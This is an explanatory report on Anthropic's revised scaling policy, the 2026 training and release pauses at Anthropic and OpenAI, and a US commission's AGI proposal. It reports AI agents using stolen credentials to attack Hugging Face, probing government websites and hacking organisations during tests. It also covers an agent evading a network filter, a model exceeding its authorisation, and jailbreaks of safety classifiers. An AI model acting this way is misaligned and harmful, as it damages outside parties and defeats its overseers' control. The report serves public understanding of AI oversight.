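The policy requires outside experts to review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts from the public version. Karnofsky explained that impartial reviewers are hard to find and that the company has little recourse if one judges it unreasonably. Anthropic was already running trial reviews. Until such reviews become routine, readers mostly have to trust the company's account of its own models.

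The Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to find a method of attacking Anthropic's systems that outperforms the hundreds of people it pays for finding flaws through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly, but it doesn't have to delay a model if it misses a goal.

Anthropic has made three smaller revisions since then:

- In version 3.1 (2 April 2026), it clarified that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. It also stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate.
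- In version 3.2 (29 April), it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- In version 3.3 (26 May), it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and its procedure for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

Version 3.3 was still current in July 2026, and none of these revisions restored the promise to pause. With version 3.1, Anthropic announced that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching research projects on unconventional security measures and completing an internal report on data retention. Meeting these goals within six weeks shows that they were achievable, but launching a security project doesn't yet improve security.

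### Ambiguous capability thresholds

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its main example, the models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show how much a model would help someone do the practical work of making a weapon, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is high either.

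Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, a study of people doing real laboratory work, to get better evidence. Karnofsky mentions a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, apparently the same one. Such a trial assigns participants to groups at random, so it can separate the effect of AI help from differences in the participants' skill. Anthropic described the results as ambiguous and added that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. The results had not been published when version 3.0 appeared, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's description of them.

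Karnofsky describes the problem as a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that a model's risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone for biological weapons in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and was still in it nine months later.

This is a good explanation of why the thresholds failed to persuade other companies and governments, but a weaker argument for dropping the promise to pause. A company can require safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has passed a threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Ambiguity makes such a rule apply to more models, which makes it more burdensome but not unworkable.

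METR warned in its 2023 proposal that tests were immature, but the proposal's escape clause required a company to declare that its own scaling was no longer safe, which assumed that the company would know. Karnofsky now thinks the wording reflected too much confidence in what evaluations would reveal.

In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (2023), Habryka doubted that anyone could devise safety benchmarks that would withstand billions of dollars of economic pressure. Greenblatt agreed that it was very tricky to decide when a company could safely move forward, but thought reasonably good tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 should be possible.

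### Safeguards that Anthropic could not provide alone

Anthropic's second reason was that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which ranks security in levels. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. The report describes it as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

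The quotation does not fully support Anthropic's argument, because the security standard that Williams and Freund say moved to the industry recommendations is level 4, one step below the level in the quotation. Karnofsky argues instead that there was too little time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect.

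Under METR's original idea, a company was supposed to pause when it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. The difficulty of the safeguards therefore justifies dropping the pause only if it is also a bad idea for one company to pause alone, as Anthropic's leaders believe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky thought that a company that paused in the grey zone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

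Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, but they think a pause would also have credibly signaled that the danger was serious and might have led others to act. No frontier developer had tried a long pause for this reason when Anthropic wrote version 3.0, so neither prediction had been tested.

METR had foreseen the competitive problem and included the escape clause to address it. At least one promoter of the idea, Karnofsky, had also foreseen the security problem. He writes that he already thought protection from state attackers was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the requirement anyway because he wanted companies to agree that such protection was desirable, start working towards it and eventually "figure something out". He also assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't do.

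Habryka says that he repeatedly told Anthropic employees their security goal was unachievable and that they dismissed his objections. An expert assessment before Anthropic adopted the goal might have exposed the problem.

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. It instead openly moved the requirements into a list of recommendations, which at least kept the original standard visible.

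### Slow progress on regulation

Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous thresholds. In 2026 it wrote that government action had been slow and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. That fairly describes US federal policy, but California, New York and the EU did adopt parts of the idea. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, though the companies still make much of that judgement themselves. As Karnofsky observes, no government has come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a pause under specified conditions.

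Anthropic's announcement presents the political climate as one of three causes of the change. But Karnofsky, who works there, writes that he had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and that he wanted the new policy mainly to correct design flaws. He acknowledges that people at Anthropic have different accounts of what changed.

METR had expected voluntary policies to be insufficient and wanted companies to lobby for regulation, but it did not promise that governments would respond. Williams and Freund argue that if only strong regulation can solve the competitive problem, Anthropic should be pushing for it harder than it has.

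Mowshowitz also objected that Karnofsky's own reasoning counted against loosening the policies. Karnofsky had observed that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do, which implies that a company that gives up a strict commitment makes it harder for governments to impose one on everybody.

### Pressure on risk assessments

The last reason is that the policy could distort judgement inside Anthropic. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt it badly and, in Karnofsky's view, brought little public benefit. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

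This claim is hard to check, because only insiders could have felt the pressure. It is believable partly because it is unflattering to the company, though it also supports a change Karnofsky had wanted for a year. The escape clause would not have removed the pressure. As Williams and Freund note, a company hoping to use the clause would have had a motive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

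Dropping the pause removes the motive to understate a model's risks, because finding them no longer forces the company to stop. Independent assessors could have reduced that pressure while keeping the pause. METR, Christiano and Campos had all called for some form of outside checking in 2023, so the need for it was well known, even if METR's proposal did not describe this particular bias. Anthropic expanded its reporting but left most outside review for later, so the people assessing a model still work for the company that wants to release it.

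### What the policy achieved

Anthropic says the old policy made it develop stronger safeguards, above all classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also says that meeting the ASL-3 standard was feasible at a reasonable cost. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

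Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) without something very like the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. A published goal with the leadership's support made it easier to get these departments to cooperate. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth so much effort.

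Habryka doubted that the safeguards would delay a serious attacker much, and estimated that anyone could bypass them with about ten hours of work. His evidence was a jailbreak for a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 safeguards were not designed to stop. But the researchers who found that jailbreak replied that they later discovered a general way past the biological filters in roughly 40 hours of work. They reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute needed many months to develop a procedure that produced a universal jailbreak, one that works for many questions. So the safeguards seem to be an obstacle, but perhaps not a large one for a skilled group already prepared to spend months on a weapon.

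The effect on security was more mixed. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to expand its security capacity, including by hiring, and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes a large file of model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that focusing on weights drew attention away from many small, ordinary improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

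He is more positive about Anthropic's 2025 report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Writing it showed staff where the safeguards were weakest. Later, when somebody proposed an exemption from the classifiers, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the exemption in the next report. The Risk Reports are meant to extend this effect to all of Anthropic's models.

### The dispute over broken promises

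Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of responsible scaling policies. He says the goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a personal interest in this account. But METR's proposal does contain an escape clause, and Karnofsky recommended one in his earlier writing. Habryka, one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, agrees that what Karnofsky told him over the years was clear and consistent.

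Habryka complains that other Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. In a public exchange in 2023, a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the promise to pause and accused the critic of not having read the document. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had only been describing what the text said, not promising that it would never change.

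Habryka answered with the analogy of a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. Even if the site had reserved the right to change its policy, it would still have misled the user.

Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Thomas went further in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, writing that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and that he was among those at fault. He maintained that Anthropic had always followed whichever version of the policy was in force.

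These admissions matter more than Habryka's recollections of private conversations because they come from people with a reason to defend the company. They support the charge that Anthropic let people rely on a promise it might not keep, but they don't show that anyone intended to deceive. It is also unclear how many people acted on the promise. Critics say some people chose their careers or supported Anthropic because of it, while Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples.

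Many of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice, and argued that nobody should treat its new statements as commitments. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports, but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

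Williams and Freund, giving their own views and not GovAI's, had mixed opinions of the change. At first they disliked it, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after considering the alternatives, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and later use the escape clause. They preferred that Anthropic admit its limits openly and publish more about its models. They still feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reporting, and they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

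The debate also changed some minds about the whole approach. Habryka argued that the AI safety community had put most of its money and talent into plans based on if-then commitments, and that these were now dead. One participant who had once disagreed with him about RSPs replied that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine", but still rejected significant parts of his argument.

Habryka wanted the people working on such commitments to campaign for immediate limits on AI development instead. But Karnofsky thought that if governments had shown too little interest even in conditional limits, an immediate pause was even less likely.

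## The pauses of 2026 as a test of the reasons for loosening

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 partly because it believed that stopping alone would not help, and it returned to that argument in June. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought a pause by one company would only change who led the field. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

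By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back some of their own work without any such agreement.

| Company and start | What it held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos | The model's skill at finding software flaws | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August |
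| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised actions during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got past a network filter | No end date announced |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |
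| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Weak safeguards against misuse | Until the safeguards improve |

### Holds and halts from February to September

Anthropic's first hold began the same month it dropped its promise. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the company declined to release Mythos publicly because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). The company's scaling policy can hardly have required the hold, since version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations.

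The summer pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for another ten days.

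Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 31 August it said it had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described this as a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than what the company had suspended. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. Axios also said that neither company was stopping development altogether.

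OpenAI's next pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

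News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI launched a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, links to a report of the launch. The launch doesn't establish whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or how much of the wider pause was still in force. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required any of these halts.

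### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced several further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called for legislation to slow AI development. He still considered a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He described Anthropic's measures as voluntary.

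Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the main initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It paused the releases because its safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

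Anthropic used the time mainly for security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal. The old policy would have required this kind of work before further scaling, though nothing indicates that it brought Anthropic up to the standard it had given up in February.

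A separate rule covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable, though safety research was exempt. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. At that pace, a 14-day wait would take up less than a third of the time between models, and a 60-day wait would be longer than the whole gap.

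Those releases also make the November announcement weaker evidence of restraint. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* refers to "costly delays", but notes that the company had continued to update its best models in recent months. Its rivals didn't noticeably slow down either. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals. Most of this happened before the essay appeared, so it wasn't a response to it. But Anthropic had disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, and no other developer is known to have responded with a similar delay.

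### The threshold Anthropic met in November

In mid-November the Financial Times reported, according to Techkoll, that Anthropic had activated part of its responsible scaling policy. The report appears to refer to the threshold for AI research. In a prospectus amendment on 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

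Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The determination was a close call. In an August report, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of less than twofold. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders can't properly check the November determination,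 because it depends partly on forecasts Anthropic has not published.

Anthropic's plans for this situation, as Zinner describes them, include:

- "eyes on everything", a system that records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI systems;
- ambitious security research;
- systematic tests of whether models pursue unintended goals, including by examining their inner workings;
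- internal tests that find more ways around the safeguards than outside bug hunters do;
- risk reports on the company's progress, subject to external review.

None of this requires a pause. Of the policy's stricter recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Version 2.2 would have required a model that passed this threshold to have protection against state attackers, which Anthropic thought it could not provide in time without a long pause. The old promise might still not have applied in November, since it depended on what a model could do rather than on expected progress. But less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, it was close to applying.

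The episode also offers some support for Karnofsky's claim that the old policy put pressure on risk assessments. Once finding that a threshold had been met no longer forced Anthropic to stop, the company declared one met based on forecasts, though it could have waited for firmer evidence. But it had another reason to make the declaration, because a company selling shares can face legal trouble if its prospectus omits a significant risk.

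### The case that unilateral restraint was feasible

Anthropic's share sale is evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that an early pause would help a company's rivals raise money. The prospectus described the pretraining delay, and investors still bought $81 billion of shares, the largest initial offering on record. The price then rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That rise is weaker evidence because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

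The summer halts are a weaker test than the Mythos hold, because a company whose agents are breaking into other organisations has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, whatever its rivals do. By holding Mythos back, Anthropic gave up about four months of general sales and, by Amodei's account, much of its lead. It still completed the record share sale five months later.

It is harder to judge whether rivals would follow a longer pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended training in the summer, but each was dealing with its own incidents. The evidence of imitation is clearer for a less demanding measure. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both commitments but wrote that neither company was giving the evaluators the full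 access it had promised.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, suggests that a serious pause might persuade even Elon Musk to cooperate, since he has often called superintelligence dangerous. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed by Scientific American, thought Musk "would never slow down", but both views are guesses.

These cases don't refute the argument for version 3.0, because that argument concerned much longer pauses. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead and its rivals keep their pace, a six-week delay uses up half its lead, while a one-year pause would leave it nine months behind. Anthropic has shown that it can withstand a six-week delay, which makes its general statements that acting alone is futile look too broad. The pauses provide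 little evidence about whether it could withstand a delay of a year.

### The case for judgement over fixed commitments

Anthropic's conduct also fits the view that a company can respond better if it isn't bound by rules it wrote years earlier. No capability threshold led it to postpone pretraining, so a policy of only if-then commitments would not have caused the delay. In August it could suspend the training environments that worried it most and continue with the rest. The risk then was that models would attack outside organisations during tests, which the thresholds for weapons and AI research were not designed to cover.

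But Anthropic could have done all this under the old policy too, because a promise to pause in some circumstances did not prevent the company from pausing in others. The events of 2026 therefore support using judgement in addition to fixed commitments much more than they support replacing those commitments with judgement.

Discretion also makes a pause hard to verify. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders have even less chance of checking the 14-day rule, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

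Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to keep its pauses short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also takes it to mean that any slowdown beyond giving evaluators access must cover the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic slowed down somewhat more than that, but only by weeks.

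### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Anthropic's decision in January will be informative if rivals release stronger models before then. If Anthropic extends the delay despite those releases because it finds its safeguards inadequate, and loses few customers or staff, the claim that competition rules out unilateral restraint would be much harder to defend. If it starts training on time, outsiders would need to know what standard it had set in advance and whether it met that standard. Embedded evaluators could confirm both if Anthropic showed them the original schedule and criteria.

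It also matters how much Anthropic and OpenAI gave up by pausing. A developer that stops one kind of training can use the same chips for another, and may lose very little. Figures for idle or diverted computing power would help show the loss, as would a comparison of the two companies' unreleased models with their rivals' before and after each pause. The pauses would be evidence that restraint spreads only if a rival delayed its own work without having had an incident, and the evidence would be stronger if the rival said it was following another company's example.

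The AI research threshold may provide the most direct test. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised to publish the company's analysis of its acceleration and where it stands under the policy. If that analysis shows the danger growing faster than the safeguards, a company relying on judgement should slow down by more than a few weeks, even though its policy no longer requires it to.

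## The US–China commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official US body, advised Congress to fund a race to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The proposal was first on the commission's list of recommendations but took up only about 130 words of a report of nearly 800 pages. Congress has not acted on it.

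### The commission and its recommendation

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. According to USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), the commission belongs to the legislative branch and can recommend laws and executive action. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. They can hold hearings but can't fund a programme or give orders to government agencies.

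The commissioners heard 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings and received briefings, some classified, according to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 voted to approve the report as a whole, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them supported the AGI programme.

The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund" a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Agencies often have to plan around annual budgets, so a longer commitment would make it easier for companies to finance buildings and power supplies that take years to complete.

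The secretary of defense would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders. The commission wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase broad enough to cover chips, electrical transformers and cloud services. Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 100,000 chips a month and has DX orders for 60,000, lower-rated orders for 20,000 and commercial orders for 50,000. It must fill the DX orders first and the lower-rated orders next, which leaves 20,000 chips for the commercial customers. The commission didn't propose a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme.

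### The evidence on China

The recommendation appears in the USCC's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter has more than 600 endnotes, and its long section on AI mostly describes an American lead.

| Area | The commission's findings |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
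| Cloud computing | Three US companies had 67% of the world market; three Chinese companies had about 8% |
| AI models | The US led, by at least one or two years on industry estimates |
| Top 2% of AI researchers | 57% worked in the US in 2022 and 12% in China |
| Data | Each country had some advantages |

The chapter also contains signs that China was catching up. In 2019, 65% of top researchers had worked in the US and less than 3% in China, but by June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models matched GPT-4 on certain measures. The commission could reasonably conclude from this that the US might lose its lead.

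But whether China was racing to AGI is a separate question, and the section on AI never mentions AGI. Most of the Chinese policies it describes have more ordinary aims, such as bringing AI into the rest of the economy through an "AI+" initiative. Officials also planned to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, to 300 quintillion operations per second. At that speed, all the hardware together could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about four days. But it was spread across the country and served many other purposes, so its total size is weak evidence of plans for AGI.

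The military evidence is similar. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had examined nearly 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020 and found 119 directly related to AI. More than half of those were for autonomous vehicles or intelligence and surveillance, neither of which requires a system that matches people at every cognitive task. The commission warned that the sample was small and predated ChatGPT.

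Some of the commission's findings suggest that China's government was willing to slow its developers down. Companies had to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions to show that the answers were "safe", and to prepare thousands more that the models would refuse to answer, many of them about politics. The commission thought such rules might hold back Chinese AI. A state that puts political control first may still want AGI, but these rules are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI that takes priority over everything else.

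The commission held its main hearing on the subject on 1 February 2024. USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) lists three panels, none devoted to AGI. They covered the risks of Chinese IT products, military uses of AI and quantum technology, and commercial uses of new technologies. The testimony CSET published covered investment in Chinese AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and how China governs the technology.

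When the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, so he had ties to an industry that could gain from the programme. Those ties are a reason to look for evidence from someone else, though his claim may still be true.

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for that evidence in the report. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that the report mentioned AGI only in the recommendation itself. He wrongly gave the whole report 344 endnotes, when the technology chapter alone has many more, but he was right that the section on AI contains no evidence for Helberg's claim.

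Lovely also examined the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan called for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by then, or about $138 billion at the exchange rate the commission used. Lovely cited a forecast that China's AI market would reach $155 billion in 2030. A government that expected AGI to transform its economy by 2030 would probably have set a higher target. Still, the plan was seven years old when the commission reported, and China's leaders could have changed their minds after ChatGPT appeared.

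More recent testimony came from Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology. According to a reply by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which Lovely published, Hsu met investors, researchers and officials in China in 2024 and found that they had no interest in an AI arms race and expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years. Hsu's account carries some weight because it went against his usual message, but he was reporting private conversations, and the people he met might not have known about any secret programme.

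The commission could have made a better case by looking at companies. Before the report appeared, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had said publicly that his company's goal was AGI. His statement would have supported a claim that some Chinese developers were pursuing AGI, though not that the state was directing or paying for a race.

### Where the idea came from

In February 2025, Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the programme, recalling what he said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". The recommendation seems to have come from him rather than from the staff's research on China, which would explain why it has so little connection with the chapter around it.

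Other commissioners already thought in similar terms. At the February 2024 hearing, Helberg described AI as "a factory for intelligence" and said that technological parity with China would mean the West was losing. He wanted dominance to be the "north star" of US policy. A year later, Kuiken called the AGI programme a "strategic North Star project". The shared phrase is consistent with a common outlook among the commissioners, but it is too ordinary to show that one took the idea from the other.

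Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, is a likely outside source of the commission's proposal. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the US had to develop superintelligence before China did. He predicted that the government would take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts with AI and cloud companies like those the Pentagon has with aircraft makers. He also expected the work to require data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

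The commission finished its report about four months later, and its proposal has the same goal, rival and method of contracting as Aschenbrenner's. But his influence is only an inference. The commission's section on AI doesn't mention him or his essays, Kuiken didn't credit him in the Axios interview, and people had compared AI to the Manhattan Project for years.

If the commissioners did borrow from Aschenbrenner, they left out much of his argument. He wrote at length about protecting AI companies from Chinese spies and controlling systems more capable than their makers. He wanted a government project partly because he thought private companies would handle both badly. The recommendation doesn't mention security or control.

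### The undefined goal

The commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" human capabilities in all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Lovely pointed out that these are different standards. A system as good as a typical professional at every kind of mental work might meet the first, but it would fail the second if the best mathematicians could still beat it.

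The commission seems to have revised its definition of AGI once. MeriTalk quoted it as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the commission's text now says "surpass". Lovely found other slips in the technology chapter, including a reference to "OpenAI, a closed model", although OpenAI is a company. He admitted that these may look like nitpicks. They don't affect the question of what China was doing, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text closely.

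The definition of AGI matters more because Congress would be paying for the result. The Manhattan Project had an obvious test of success, whether a bomb exploded. In an AGI project, officials would have to decide which system counted and when to stop spending, and contractors would have reason to argue for whichever standard suited them.

The commission also left open who would make the main technical decisions. Leading AI companies have different methods and compete for the same staff and chips. A single programme would have to merge them, choose between them or pay for several approaches at once. It would need rules on whether foreign researchers could take part and whether the public could use the results. Officials would also have to choose between data centres for training and for inference, which often need different locations.

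Kuiken told Axios that the commission had left the design to the executive branch. That is a fair answer about management, since an advisory body can't run a programme. It is less convincing about cost and purpose, because the commission was asking Congress to provide the money.

He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had both worked through contracts with industry. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. But the US Army directed the Manhattan Project, and the government owned its main plants. A modern programme could buy computing from private companies without controlling their research, or it could take control of the research. The recommendation allows either approach, and the two would have very different effects on safety and competition.

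### How large the programme could be

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such a programme could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be 2,000 times the threshold in the Biden order and about 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The estimate assumed that the government would pool the country's AI chips and that the US would spend the same share of GDP as it did on Apollo at its peak, about 0.8%, or roughly $244 billion a year.

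The estimate is useful because the commission gave no figures of its own, but it covers only how much computation money and central control might make possible. Nobody knew whether a training run of that size would produce AGI, or whether developers could get further with better methods and more inference compute. The programme would also need several gigawatts of electricity when new data centres were already waiting for power.

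Private companies were already spending at this level. By mid-2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had announced roughly $300 billion of capital spending for the year. Not all of it was for AI, and each company kept its own chips. The government would therefore have contributed more by combining the companies' resources and speeding up access to power than by supplying money. The commission asked for funding and priority orders but didn't propose pooling the chips, which was central to Epoch AI's result.

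### The risk of sabotage and escalation

In March 2025, four months after the commission reported, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against the programme on strategic grounds in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They agreed with the commission that very powerful AI could decide the balance of power, but thought this made an open race more dangerous.

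Their argument runs in three steps:

1. If one country seems close to superintelligence, its rivals may fear that it will soon be able to dominate or disarm them.
2. The rivals would then have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They would have the means to do so, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and go on to attack power supplies or the buildings themselves.

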